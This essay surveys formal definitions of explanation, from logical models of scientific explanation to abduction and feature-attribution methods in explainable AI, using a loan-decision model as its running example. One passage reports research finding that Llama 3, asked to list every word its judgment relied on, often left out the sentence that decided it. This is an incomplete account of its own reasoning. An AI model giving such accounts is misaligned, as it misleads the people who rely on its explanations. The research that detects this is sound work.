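In 1961 Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed that the verification clause was not enough. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, gives a rough version of their result: any theory can explain any fact that it shares no predicates with. (A predicate is a word for a property or relation, such as "is mortal".) More precisely, suppose T is a true general law and E is a true statement about particular things, neither is a truth of logic, they share no predicates, and the language has enough other names and predicates. Then some law T′ that follows from T explains E under the 1948 definition.

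Salmon demonstrates the construction by explaining why Hempel is male from the premise that everyone is imperfect. The same steps can explain the loan denial from the premise that everyone is mortal:

| Statement | Content |
|---|---|
| T, the original law | Everyone is mortal. |
| E, the fact | The model denied her. |
| T′, the weaker law | For any people x and y, either x is mortal, or the model denies y if y is under 30. |
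| C, the conditions | If her brother is mortal or she is not under 30, then the model denied her. |

T′ follows from T, because if everyone is mortal then "x is mortal" is true of every x. C is true because the model did deny her. E follows from T′ and C:

1. Applied to her brother and her, T′ entails that either he is mortal, or the model denied her if she is under 30.
2. If he is mortal, the model denied her, by C.
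3. If he is not mortal, the model denied her if she is under 30, by T′. It also denied her if she is not under 30, by C.
4. Either way, the model denied her.

C alone does not entail that the model denied her. If her brother were immortal and she were under 30, C would be true whether or not the model denied her.

That possibility also satisfies the verification clause. The basic sentences "her brother is not mortal" and "she is under 30" together entail C but not the denial. They contradict T, so the explanation needs a weaker law as its theory. They are consistent with T′, which allows for an immortal brother as long as the model denies everyone under 30.

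So the definition accepts human mortality, slightly reworded, as the general law behind a loan decision. In Salmon's equally strange example, someone starts from the economic principle that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the last, and derives a law that "explains" the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. He points out that the derived law does the explaining, not the original one. The theorem therefore does not quite prove that every law explains every fact. This distinction helps little, since someone can derive a suitable law from almost any starting point.

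He traces both this construction and the Everest example to the basic logical rule that p implies "p or q" for any q. T′ is the original law with an irrelevant alternative attached, and C is true only because the fact it is supposed to explain is true.

### Repairs

Kaplan (1961), in *Explanation Revisited*, set out three requirements that any definition of explanation should meet:

- If a theory explains a fact, so does any theory that entails it.
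- If a theory explains some facts, it also explains whatever follows from them.
- In at least one language, some theory explains some true statements but not others.

The first requirement closes the gap Salmon noted. If the reworded law explains the denial, "everyone is mortal" must explain it too. Kaplan proved that the 1948 definition fails the first two requirements.

Kaplan traced the trouble to the verification clause, which requires only that some possible set of basic sentences entail C. In the loan case, the set includes "her brother is not mortal", which is false. Kaplan required the sentences to be true, and he showed that this amounts to requiring C to be a list of true basic sentences joined by "and". Under his final definition, a theory directly explains a fact if the theory and such a list together entail it, the list alone does not, and the fact is a basic sentence or several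 basic sentences joined by "or". The theory also explains anything that follows from the facts it directly explains. This definition meets all three requirements. It excludes "if H, then denied" because a conditional is not a list of basic sentences joined by "and".

Kaplan said his intuition about one consequence of the second requirement was unclear. Suppose the model denies a different applicant because he has defaulted before. By the second requirement, the model's rule also explains why "he has defaulted or the model denied him" is true, since this follows from the denial. But the obvious way to derive it starts from "he has defaulted", which entails it without the rule, so it looks like self-explanation. Kaplan kept the requirement because it seemed plausible in general and because it blocked another of the 1961 constructions.

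A more serious problem here is that Kaplan's definition allows paraphrases. Hempel and Oppenheim count a general statement as a law even if it is true only because of what its words mean. Their example is that all fathers are male. Kaplan adopts their notion of a theory, so "He is male because he is a father" meets his definition, with "all fathers are male" as the law. So does "the model denied her because she does not qualify", even if "qualify" only means "get the model's approval". The law is that the model denies everyone who does not qualify, and "she does not qualify" is a basic sentence that does not entail the denial by its logical form alone.

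Jaegwon Kim proposed a different repair in 1963. As Salmon reports it, the fact must not entail any part of C when C is written in *conjunctive normal form*, that is, as parts joined by "and", each made up of basic sentences joined by "or". The conditions in the mortality example have two parts: "if her brother is mortal, the model denied her" and "if she is not under 30, the model denied her". The denial entails both, so the explanation fails. Niiniluoto describes a similar, later proposal by Raimo Tuomela, which requires the fact to be logically independent of each component of the explanation. This would also exclude "if H, then denied", because the denial entails it.

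These conditions depend on how a statement is divided into parts. "Her income is low" is equivalent to "her income is low or the model denied her, and her income is low or the model did not deny her". The denial entails the first part, so anyone using this longer version would have to reject a good explanation. The definition therefore has to specify which version to use. Requiring the shortest one would be reasonable, but the test would then depend on how a statement is written as well as what it means.

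*Kim on Deductive Explanation* (1970) counts Kim's proposal as two extra conditions and shows that the repaired definition still allows a trivial construction very like the one from 1961. Salmon nevertheless treats the 1961 result as a technical defect, and he credits both Kaplan and Kim with fixing it through technical changes. Elsewhere in the same history, he writes that he and others have come to expect purely formal definitions of explanation to fail. The 1970 result fits this second view better, at least for Kim's version. It does not apply to Kaplan's version, which has a different weakness in that it accepts paraphrases as explanations.

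### Requiring that the explanation and the fact not be equivalent

A simpler rule would forbid any explanation that is equivalent to the fact it explains. This rule fails whether "equivalent" means equivalent by logic alone or equivalent given a background theory, though it seems to capture what is wrong with "she does not qualify".

Suppose the test uses everything in the theory, including the model's rule. Given that rule, "the model denied her" is equivalent to "she has a low income and high debt, or she has defaulted before". The test therefore rules out the second statement as a restatement of the first. Yet no general answer would be more informative to someone who asks what leads the model to deny people. "Low income and high debt" passes only because it is less complete, leaving out one of the two routes to denial.

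If the test uses logic alone, the general answer passes, but so does "she does not qualify", because logic alone does not connect "qualify" with "approve". "Denied, and not urban" passes both versions of the test, since the model also denies some applicants who live in the city.

The next table compares these tests with the earlier definitions, using a theory that contains the model's rule, the irrelevant statement H and the definition of "qualify".

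| Proposed explanation of the denial | Aliseda's conditions | Kaplan's definition | Not equivalent by logic alone | Not equivalent given the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Denied" | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| "Denied, and not urban" | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| "If H, then denied" | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| "She does not qualify" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
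| "Low income and high debt, or previous default" | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| "Low income and high debt" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The five-value list | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Because the general answer contains an "or", Kaplan's definition excludes it as a statement of particular conditions, but the same information can still appear in the explanation as the law.

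No column both excludes the first four rows and allows the general answer. A theorist could do better by combining the tests, keeping Kaplan's definition and adding that the particular conditions must not entail the fact, even together with definitions. "She does not qualify" would then fail, because it entails the denial by the definition of "qualify". "Low income and high debt" would still pass, because it entails the denial only together with the model's rule, which is a fact about the model and not a definition.

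This works only if she can tell definitions from facts, which is not always easy with a computer program. If an engineer wrote the loan model by hand, its code might contain a line that defines "deny" as "low income and high debt, or previous default". That line is in one sense a definition, but it also records a choice the engineer could have made differently. The name "refusal direction" raises the same difficulty, because it may be only a label or may refer to something a researcher has measured independently. A sentence that uses the name has the same logical form in both cases, so a test of form alone cannot distinguish them.

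She could ask whether each phrase would still describe exactly the people the model denies if the bank retrained the model to follow a different rule. The phrase "do not qualify" would, but the one about low income and high debt, or a previous default, might not. By this standard, the first phrase restates the denial and the second explains it.

But someone has to decide which changes to consider. When the question is why the model denied this applicant, it makes sense to consider models with other rules, because the answer should show which rule this model follows. Citing the rule becomes a restatement when the question is about the rule itself, even though the logical content of the citation is the same. A definition can state precisely what counts as a restatement once someone has fixed the fact, the theory and the meanings of the words, but logical content alone does not settle those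 choices. One practical way to settle some of them is to list in advance the words an explanation may use, leaving out "denied" and "qualify".

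## Limiting what an explanation may mention

The most common way to stop a program from explaining a fact by restating it is to give the program a fixed list of statements it may use as hypotheses and to leave that fact off the list. Logicians call the statements on such a list *abducibles*.

Liberatore and Schaerf, in *Compilability of Abduction*, define an abduction problem by a set of hypotheses, a set of observations (or "manifestations") and a theory. An explanation is any subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observations.

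In Liberatore and Schaerf's example, someone copies a colleague's macros into a document, and the typesetting program TeX cannot compile it. The theory lists four possible causes: the author gave a macro the wrong arguments, the macros need a certain package, the macros are incompatible with that package, or the author has the wrong version of TeX. It also states that the macros cannot both need the package and be incompatible with it. With the four causes as hypotheses, there are 11 explanations, one for every combination that avoids this contradiction. The statement "the document does not compile", which Liberatore and Schaerf call "a tautology, not an explanation", is consistent with the theory and entails the observation, but it is not one of the hypotheses.

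An engineer could treat the loan model in the same way. Her theory is the model's rule, and her list contains ten statements, a "yes" and a "no" for each of the five inputs. "Denied" is not on the list, so the program cannot use it, either alone or as part of "Denied, and not urban". The list also excludes the conditional about the bank's branch in Leeds, and "She does not qualify" as long as the engineer leaves it off. The engineer still has to decide whether "qualify" means anything beyond the model's approval, but only once, when she writes the list, and nobody needs a formal test for it afterwards.

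Limiting explanations to a short list of permitted statements therefore excludes every trivial explanation that met at least one of the formal definitions. It does not exclude explanations with too much detail. The explanation that lists five values consists of five permitted statements, so it is allowed, as is "low income and high debt".

### Facts, defaults and conjectures

David Poole's program Theorist also works from a list. As Boutilier and Becher present it, the user supplies *facts*, known to be true, *defaults*, normally true, and *conjectures*, which the program may use to explain but not to predict. A set of conjectures explains an observation if the program can add defaults to it so that the combined set is consistent with the facts and, together with them, entails the observation.

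Suppose the engineer adds the default assumption that people who apply for this loan have high debts. "Low income" then explains the denial without mentioning debt, because the default supplies that fact. If she learns that the applicant has no debts, the default conflicts with the facts and "low income" no longer explains the denial.

The program can choose which default rules to use, so one conjecture can explain opposite facts. In Boutilier and Becher's example, the defaults are that university students are adults, that adults have jobs and that university students don't have jobs. "She is a student" can then explain why one person has a job, using the first two defaults, and why another doesn't, using the third. Boutilier and Becher suggest a stricter standard, under which the observation must follow however the program resolves conflicts between defaults. The list of what an explanation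 may mention doesn't affect how well the explanation supports the fact.

### Choosing what goes on the list

Boutilier and Becher describe a list of conjectures as a crude pragmatic "theory" for excluding irrelevant detail. If "the sprinkler was on" explains the wet grass, so does "the sprinkler was on and Fred's office door was open", but a program whose list has no conjecture about Fred's door will never include the door in an explanation.

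The pragmatic part of this approach is deciding what to put on the list. Once the list exists, it works as a semantic criterion, because anyone can check whether a statement is on it without knowing who asked the question or why. Liberatore and Schaerf want only *first causes*. A lack of voltage at the starter motor explains why a car won't start, but they reject this explanation because the real problem is the battery. A mechanic who has just fitted a new battery might want to hear about the voltage, and would need a different list.

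The engineer would face the same choice if the loan model calculated a risk score and denied everyone who scored above 50. For the applicant, "Her score was above 50" is barely more than a restatement of the denial. But it would help an engineer who suspects a bug find out whether the model went wrong before or after it calculated the score.

A list also prevents a fact from being restated as its own explanation only if the fact is not on the list. Both definitions allow the fact being explained to be one of the permitted hypotheses. In Boutilier and Becher's example, "she has a job" is a conjecture, and it explains itself. The risk is greater in the cases that interest Liberatore and Schaerf, where the theory and the hypotheses stay the same while the observations change, so that a program can do some of its work in advance. The engineer's list, written to explain denials, contains "her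 income is low". If someone asks the same program why the applicant's income is low, it can give that hypothesis as the answer.

She could remove the fact from the list before each question. But she would also have to remove anything that means the same, and the list was supposed to make recognising such statements unnecessary.

### When the true cause is missing

The student example also has the default that Republicans are not pacifists. "He is a Republican" would be an obvious explanation of why someone is not a pacifist, but it isn't among the conjectures, so Theorist finds no explanation. Boutilier and Becher remark that we might want to accept this explanation anyway.

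Finding no explanation is a less serious problem than finding only wrong ones. If the TeX user's real mistake were a misspelt command, the program would still output its 11 explanations, and none of them would mention the spelling.

The result depends on what the theory contains. Suppose a bug in the bank's software denies everyone who applies on a Sunday, including an applicant with a high income, no debts and no previous default. If the theory contains her file, no true statement on the list entails the denial, so the program returns nothing and the engineer knows something is missing. If the theory contains only the model's rule, the program may return the false explanation that she has defaulted before.

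### Explanations made of input features

In explainable AI, an explanation may usually mention only the model's inputs, whose values are already known. *Feature attribution* methods pick out the inputs that matter to an output. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) treats such an explanation as a selection (which inputs the method shows) paired with the values of those inputs. The loan model's output, "denied", is not an input, so it cannot appear in the explanation. For any one applicant there are 32 possible explanations, from the empty selection to all five values.

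People can learn a lot from explanations of this kind. Puli and colleagues cite one team that used feature attributions to show that a system for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays could rely on signals unrelated to the body, and another that used them to discover a new class of antibiotics.

But the restriction also excludes reasoning. Puli and colleagues imagine a model that correctly answers "Eileen Gu" when asked who won the ski halfpipe at the X Games three years after her debut in 2021. A method that selects words from the question might return "ski halfpipe" and the phrase about the debut, which would not help anyone see how the model got its answer. They would prefer the intermediate steps, such as that three years after 2021 is 2024 and that Gu won in 2024. The second step contains the answer, which shows how hard it is to let an explanation state a model's reasoning without also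 letting it state the model's conclusion.

### Hiding the answer in the selection

An explanation that mentions only inputs can still be a restatement. Suppose a loan model's decisions don't depend on the applicant's age or whether she lives in a city, but an explanation method shows her age whenever the model denies her and whether she lives in a city whenever it approves her. Every explanation gives the true value of a permitted input, yet anyone who knows the method's rule can tell the decision from which input appears. In Puli and colleagues' image example of the same trick, the method shows a single pixel from the right half of the image if the answer is "dog" and one from the left half if it is "cat".

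This is *encoding*. The method conveys the answer through which inputs it selects, and not through their values.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that methods then in use could learn such a code without anyone designing it. Two of these methods, L2X and INVASE, train a pair of neural networks together. The *selector* receives the whole input and picks a few features, and the *predictor* predicts the label from those features alone. Training favours pairs that predict correctly from few features. The selector can achieve this by computing the label and encoding it in its choice of features, while the predictor learns which label each choice stands for. Such a code works as well as the informative features that the designers hoped the selector would have to find.

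Jethani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a code is the best solution. If the inputs determine the label, there are at least as many inputs as possible labels, and training penalises every extra feature, the best-scoring pair never selects more than one feature. The loan model has five inputs and two possible decisions, so the pair could show the applicant's age when the decision is a denial and nothing when it is an approval. When the label is uncertain, different combinations of features can stand for different probabilities.

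To find out whether this happens in practice, they built an evaluator called EVAL-X. It is a separate model that learns to predict labels from random selections of features. A random selection carries no information about the label, so EVAL-X can learn only what the values of the features indicate. They then compared it with each method's own predictor on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits:

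| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X showed its predictor one pixel per image, and the predictor identified the digit 96% of the time, nearly as often as a model that saw the whole image (97.8%). EVAL-X did about as well as random guessing among ten digits. BASE-X, another jointly trained method built for comparison, signalled some of the 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none. In REAL-X, the proposed remedy, the predictor learns from random selections, as EVAL-X does, so it cannot learn a code.

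They also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X came last with 3.57. An encoded explanation restates the prediction only if it can be decoded. Here only the predictor can decode it, so a radiologist sees an irrelevant patch of an X-ray.

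### Inputs that decide which other inputs matter

Jethani and colleagues found a subtler fault in the same methods. For example, a different lender's model might look only at income if the applicant is under 30, and only at debt if she is older. It denies young applicants with low incomes and older applicants with high debts. A method explains a 25-year-old's denial by "low income" and a 40-year-old's by "high debt". Both explanations name an input that the decision depended on, but no explanation ever mentions age, which determined which input the model used. The explanations would therefore not help an applicant who wanted to complain about age discrimination.

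Inputs like age in this example are *control flow* inputs. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example using troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, doctors learn most about the risk of death from images of the heart. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. When a method shows only one of these images, readers can't see that the troponin level determined why that image mattered.

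"Have We Learned to Explain?" (Jethani et al., 2021) proves that when a selector and a predictor are trained jointly, the best-scoring solution leaves out control flow inputs, which determine which other inputs matter. On three artificial datasets, each with one such input, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, INVASE in 38% to 47%, and REAL-X in all cases.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues gave a definition that covers both the arbitrary code and the hidden control flow input. It compares the probability of the label given only the values that the explanation shows with the probability given both those values and the fact that the method chose to show those inputs. If the two differ, the selection itself carries information about the label.

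Formally, let *v* be a set of inputs and *a* their values in some case. Let *E* be 1 when the method selects exactly *v*, and 0 otherwise. The method encodes if, for explanations that occur with positive probability, the label and *E* are statistically dependent given that the inputs in *v* have the values *a*.

Take the lender that treats young and old applicants differently, and suppose that every combination of inputs is equally common. The model denies 75% of applicants with low incomes: everyone under 30, and the half of the older ones who have high debts. But the method shows "low income" only to applicants under 30, all of whom the model denies. A low income alone makes denial 75% likely, but knowing that the method showed it makes denial certain, so the method encodes. The gap is larger with the arbitrary code for the original loan model. That model denies 20 of the 32 possible applicants,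 and the proportion is the same at any age. Being under 30 therefore makes denial 62.5% likely, while knowing that the method showed the applicant's age makes it certain.

Puli and colleagues prove that a method encodes only if it meets two conditions. The values it shows must leave some doubt about whether it would have selected those inputs, and the selection must add information about the label. For example, a method could show income for applicants who live in a city and debt for the others. Its selections would be unpredictable from the values, but if where people live is unrelated to their finances, the selections would reveal nothing about the original model's decision, and the method would not encode.

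The definition is a semantic criterion because it doesn't refer to a reader. It does refer to a population, so whether a method encodes can change even if the method and the model stay the same. The method in the last example would encode if people in cities tended to have higher debts. The label can be either the correct answer, as in the MNIST test, or the output of a particular model. Explaining a model requires using that model's outputs as the labels.

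The definition assumes that the method is given only the inputs. Some methods produce a different explanation for each possible label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) showed that these methods, if given the correct label, can also mislead by leaving out the features that count against it, which makes the label look more certain than it should.

### Testing for encoding

The simplest test would be the sufficiency measure, which runs the original model on the selected inputs alone, but it needs a stand-in value for the missing inputs. Suppose a missing input again counts as "no" for the lender with the age rule. For the 40-year-old, the model receives "high debt" and treats her as someone over 30, so it still denies her and the explanation gets a perfect score. For the 25-year-old, it receives "low income" and treats her as someone over 30 with no debts, so it approves her and the explanation gets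 the worst score. Both explanations leave out the applicant's age, and they score differently only because of the stand-in value. Jethani and colleagues object more generally that a model's output on such incomplete inputs can be unreliable, because the inputs are unlike its training data.

Two other tests, ROAR and FRESH, avoid this by training a new model. As Puli and colleagues describe them, both tests remove the selected inputs and check how well the new model predicts the label from the rest. An explanation gets the best score if the rest is useless, but the rest is also useless when an explanation hides a control flow input. For example, without the 25-year-old's income, her age and debts don't help predict whether the model denied her. Puli and colleagues proved that both tests can give their best score to an encoding explanation.

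EVAL-X does better. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label, so 0 is perfect and lower numbers are worse. Puli and colleagues proved that only non-encoding explanations can get the best possible score, which they call *weak detection*. They wanted *strong detection*, in which every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one, but EVAL-X does not achieve this. When explanations for the lender with the age rule may show only one input, the method that hides age scores −0.29, while a method that always shows age scores −0.69, because age alone does not make denial more or less likely.

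They therefore proposed STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is the average *mutual information* between the label and the selection, given the values shown. This measures how much someone who already knows the values would learn about the label from the selection, and it is zero only when the method does not encode. In their experiments they multiplied the penalty by 20, which would lower the score of the method that hides age from −0.29 to −4.6. A non-encoding explanation can't score below one that shows nothing, so any explanation that scores lower must encode.

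One experiment used images made of four patches. The two on the left were a solid colour, and the two on the right were photographs of a cat or a dog. If the colour was blue, the upper photograph determined the label, and if it was red, the lower one did. An explanation that showed only the relevant photograph, and so hid the role of colour, scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, while one that always showed the lower photograph scored −0.61. STRIPE-X reversed the order, scoring the first −0.87 and the second −0.61, and the threshold was −0.69.

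REAL-X, the remedy from 2021, failed this test. When Puli and colleagues allowed it to show one patch, it showed the relevant photograph and hid the colour on every image. This need not contradict the earlier result in which it always selected the control flow input, because there it could select as many inputs as it needed, with a small penalty for each. A single patch cannot show both the colour and the photograph. People ask for short explanations because they are easier to understand, but a strict limit on length can itself make a method more likely to encode.

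Language models can also select words from their input as an explanation. Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3, a 2024 model, on short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked the model for the sentiment about the film and the words that mattered, and told it to include every word it had based its selection on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective that was. The explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below the threshold of −0.69. A clear instruction therefore did not prevent encoding in this model, but the reviews all followed one template, so the result does not show how common the fault is in ordinary use.

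### What the tests for encoding allow

STRIPE-X is more convincing as a way of flagging problematic explanations than as a way of ranking explanations. Strong detection requires an explanation that shows nothing to rank above one that shows the 25-year-old's low income but not the role of her age. She might reasonably prefer the second, since a higher income would get her the loan.

The guarantee also requires a large enough multiplier. In the proof, that size depends on the explanation, and one that encodes only slightly needs a very large multiplier, so any fixed number, such as 20, may let slight encoding through. A larger number magnifies errors in the penalty, which is estimated from trained models, so a harmless explanation will score badly if the estimate is too high. EVAL-X relies on estimates too. Puli and colleagues mention an experiment on retinal images in which short explanations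 scored higher than the complete image, which should be impossible with accurate estimates.

The scores for the original loan model show what else gets through. The table assumes that all 32 possible applicants are equally common, that the estimates are exact and that the multiplier is 20:

| What the method shows | EVAL-X | Encoding penalty | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age if denied, city if approved | −0.66 | 0.66 | −13.9 |
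| Nothing | −0.66 | 0 | −0.66 |
| Always whether she lives in a city | −0.66 | 0 | −0.66 |
| All five values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The fewest values that settle the decision | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The disguised restatement scores lowest by a wide margin. The method in the bottom row, which gives "low income and high debt" for the applicant in the original example, gets a perfect score. It cannot encode, because the values already determine the decision and the choice of which values to list adds no information. The five-value list cannot encode either, for the same reason, and it also gets a perfect score even though three of its values made no difference.

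## Removing detail an explanation does not need

The logical definitions of explanation, the lists of permitted statements and the tests for encoding all accept the five-value list. To exclude it, someone has to check whether the denial depended on each value. For the loan model, it is easy to delete the values that the denial did not depend on. But it is not always clear which details are unnecessary, and a strong preference for general explanations can lead back to the restatement.

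### Office doors and lawn covers

Under Boutilier and Becher's definition, an explanation of the wet grass can mention Fred's office door as well as the sprinkler. If the gardener knows nothing about the door, the explanation can include either an open door or a shut one. The most plausible worlds where the sprinkler is on include some with the door open and some with it shut, and the grass is wet in all of them.

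A cover would have kept the lawn dry, so "It rained and nothing was covering the lawn" contains no irrelevant facts as an explanation of wet grass. But lawns are normally uncovered, so a speaker can leave out the second half. Boutilier and Becher suggest that a program could also leave such conditions unstated and supply them if someone questions the explanation.

What a speaker can leave out depends on what is normal. Suppose it rains most days and the gardener usually keeps her lawn covered. The natural explanation of the wet grass is then that someone took the cover off, and the speaker doesn't need to mention the rain. Rain and covers affect grass in the same way as before, and only the gardener's expectations have changed. A program can therefore work out that the door is irrelevant using only information about how grass gets wet, but to work out that it can omit the cover, it also needs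 information about what its listener takes for granted.

Both cases suggest preferring weaker explanations, those that make fewer claims, but an explanation can be too weak. "It rained or the lawn was covered" is weaker than "it rained", and it still explains the wet grass under the definition. The gardener finds a covered lawn much less plausible than rain, so in the most plausible worlds where either is true, it rained and the lawn was not covered. Boutilier and Becher object that this explanation is less informative than "it rained", and that it wrongly suggests a covered lawn could explain wet grass by itself.

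An explanation of the applicant's denial could have the same fault. "She has a low income and high debt, or she has defaulted before" is true and guarantees the denial, but she has never defaulted, so the part about default is irrelevant.

### Simple explanations and specific ones

Boutilier and Becher leave all of this to pragmatics. Levesque (1989), in *A Knowledge-Level Account of Abduction*, instead based abduction on a formal model of an agent's beliefs and built a preference for simplicity into the theory. If the agent believes everything that follows from her beliefs, his version of abduction matches what an assumption-based truth maintenance system does. Such a system records which sets of assumptions support each conclusion and discards any set that contains a smaller one supporting the same conclusion.

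According to Boutilier and Becher, Levesque's notion of simplicity is syntactic, meaning it depends on how the explanation is worded. Mentioning Fred's door makes an explanation longer, so a syntactic test can exclude it. But the result depends on the available words. Suppose the bank calls applicants "starters" if they are under 30 and live outside the city. "Low income, high debt, starter" looks simpler than "low income, high debt, under 30, not urban", though it contains the same two useless details.

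People sometimes want a more detailed explanation, not a simpler one. Boutilier and Becher cite Jerry Hobbs and colleagues for the view that interpreting language often requires the most specific explanation. For example, a customer might write to a support desk, "It's doing it again." The safest explanation of her message is that something has happened to her more than once. But the support worker needs to know what happened, so he needs a more specific explanation, such as that her printer has jammed again, even though it is more likely to be wrong. The loan applicant, by contrast, already knows her age, and repeating it tells her nothing about the model.

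A specific detail can also be a pure guess. *A Measure of Arbitrariness in Abductive Explanations* (Caroprese, Trubitsyna and colleagues, 2014) describes a hypothetical security breach of a warehouse's computer system. Only account holders could be responsible. Staff have accounts if they have finished their training and hold current security clearance, and visitors have them if the head of IT approved it. The records list Tom and Mary as staff and Dan as a visitor, and show that Tom has finished his training.

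To blame Tom, investigators have to assume that he gained unauthorised access and that his clearance is current. Blaming Dan also takes two assumptions. If both men can prove their innocence, the next simplest explanations need three. One explanation is that Mary did it, with her training finished and her clearance current. Another is that the culprit was somebody the records don't mention, such as Alice, who was a visitor and had approval.

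Counting assumptions doesn't separate these two explanations, but the investigators have no reason to name Alice, since any other unknown name would do as well. If they replace Mary's name with an unknown one, the explanation fails, because it doesn't establish that the new person is on the staff. Caroprese and colleagues measure an explanation's *degree of arbitrariness* by how many independent substitutions of this kind it allows, and prefer explanations that allow none. The investigators could avoid the arbitrary choice by blaming "some visitor", but Caroprese and colleagues object that this lacks specificity.

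### Minimal sufficient reasons

For models with a fixed set of inputs, computer scientists have a standard way of removing unnecessary input values from an explanation. A *sufficient reason* for an output is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) define this formally in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*. Let *c* be the output of model κ for the input *v*. A set of features *X* is sufficient if κ(*x*) = *c* for every possible input *x* that matches *v* on every feature in *X*. It is *minimal* if no smaller set within it is sufficient.

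A set of the applicant's values is sufficient for her denial if it includes both "low income" and "high debt". Each of the other three values can be present or absent, so there are eight sufficient sets, but only "low income and high debt" is minimal.

An algorithm can find a minimal sufficient reason by deletion:

1. Start with all the input's values.
2. Choose a value and check whether the remaining ones would still be sufficient without it.
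3. If they would, delete it. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Repeat this for each of the other values.

For the applicant, the algorithm keeps "low income", because people with her other four values and a higher income get the loan. It keeps "high debt" for the same reason. It then deletes "no default", "under 30" and "not urban", since the model would deny her whatever those values were. One pass is enough, because removing values from an insufficient set can never make it sufficient. A value kept early is therefore still necessary at the end.

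The order of deletion can affect the result. Suppose another applicant has a low income, high debt and a previous default. If the algorithm deletes the default first, it ends with "low income and high debt". If it deletes her income first, it then deletes her debt and ends with "previous default". Both reasons are minimal, though only the second is as short as possible. She needs to know both, because dealing with only one would not get her the loan.

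Explanations of even simple models often include unnecessary detail. *No silver bullet* (2023) examines decision trees, which reach an output by testing features of the input in sequence. People naturally explain the output by listing the test results. If a tree for the loan model tests defaults, then income, then debt, the list is "no default, low income, high debt", which includes the one value in the applicant's favour. In a tree built from a tic-tac-toe dataset, one such list contained five values when two of them were enough. The paper also cites a proof that a list can include every feature in the model when a single one would be enough.

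A decision list applies the first rule whose conditions the input meets. Those conditions can omit detail that an explanation needs and include detail that it doesn't. In one example from *No silver bullet*, the rule that applied had three conditions, but they were not sufficient for the result, because changing two other features would have triggered an earlier rule with the opposite result. Adding one of those features to the explanation solved this, and one of the original three conditions was then unnecessary.

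Checking whether a set of feature values is sufficient can be very slow for complex models, because the values left out can combine in a huge number of ways. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a faster method that checks only a sample of inputs. It works even when nobody can see inside the model, but its explanations can be wrong for inputs outside the sample. For example, a model's classification of a mouse as a mammal might be explained by the fact that it feeds its young milk, and its classification of an eagle as not a mammal by the fact that it lays eggs. These explanations can't both be right, because a platypus does both, but a sample with no platypuses would not reveal the conflict.

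### Coverage

An explanation's *coverage* is the set of cases to which it applies. When the algorithm deletes a value, the explanation covers more cases. The following table compares several explanations of the applicant's denial, again using the 32 possible applicants:

| Explanation | Applicants it covers | Share of them that the model denies |
|---|---|---|
| The five-value list | 1 | 100% |
| "Low income and high debt" | 8 | 100% |
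| "Low income and high debt, or previous default" | 20 | 100% |
| "The output was deny" | 20 | 100% |
| "Low income" | 16 | 75% |
| No values at all | 32 | 62.5% |

Wide coverage seems desirable because an explanation that applies to eight applicants helps people predict more decisions than one that applies to a single applicant. But among explanations that guarantee a denial, none covers more applicants than "the output was deny". The full rule covers just as many, although it mentions a default that this applicant never had. Minimal sufficient reasons exclude both explanations only because they can list input values but can't mention the output or use "or".

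### Inputs that depend on each other

Coverage is still useful for comparing minimal sufficient reasons. Cooper and Amgoud show that minimality can leave redundant reasons when some combinations of inputs are impossible. In one of their examples, a model gives a positive result to anyone who is a woman or is pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. "She is a woman" and "she is pregnant" are both minimal sufficient reasons for a pregnant woman's result. The second is redundant because the first applies to every pregnant person.

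A minimal reason can even cite an input that the model ignores. Suppose only homeowners have mortgages, and a lender's model approves everyone without a mortgage but does not use home ownership. If an applicant has neither a home nor a mortgage, "no mortgage" is a minimal sufficient reason for her approval. "No home" is also one, because it guarantees that she has no mortgage.

A single decision can have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. For example, a form might have 20 yes/no questions and a 21st box that records whether at least ten answers are "yes", and the model might use only the box. If someone answers "yes" to every question, any ten of her answers are a minimal sufficient reason. That gives 184,756 reasons made up entirely of inputs the model never used. The only other minimal sufficient reason is the box itself.

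Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping a sufficient reason only if no other sufficient reason covers all the same cases and more. This removes "she is pregnant", "no home" and all 184,756 sets of ten answers. If two minimal reasons cover the same cases, the strictest version of their rule keeps only one. Checking whether a set is sufficient is already *co-NP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether it also has the widest coverage is *Π₂ᵖ-complete*, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

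But an input can have wide coverage without influencing the model. If every homeowner had a mortgage, "no home" and "no mortgage" would cover the same people, and the method could keep the wrong one. A worse case would arise if the bank added a sixth input to the loan model, a warning flag from an older program that applies the same rule. The model ignores the flag, but the flag is on for exactly the 20 possible applicants whom the model denies. "The flag is on" would then be a sufficient reason with wider coverage than "low income and high debt", so the method would discard the useful explanation and keep the flag. The flag is as uninformative as "denied" to anyone who wants to know the rule, but it passes the vocabulary restriction because it is an input.

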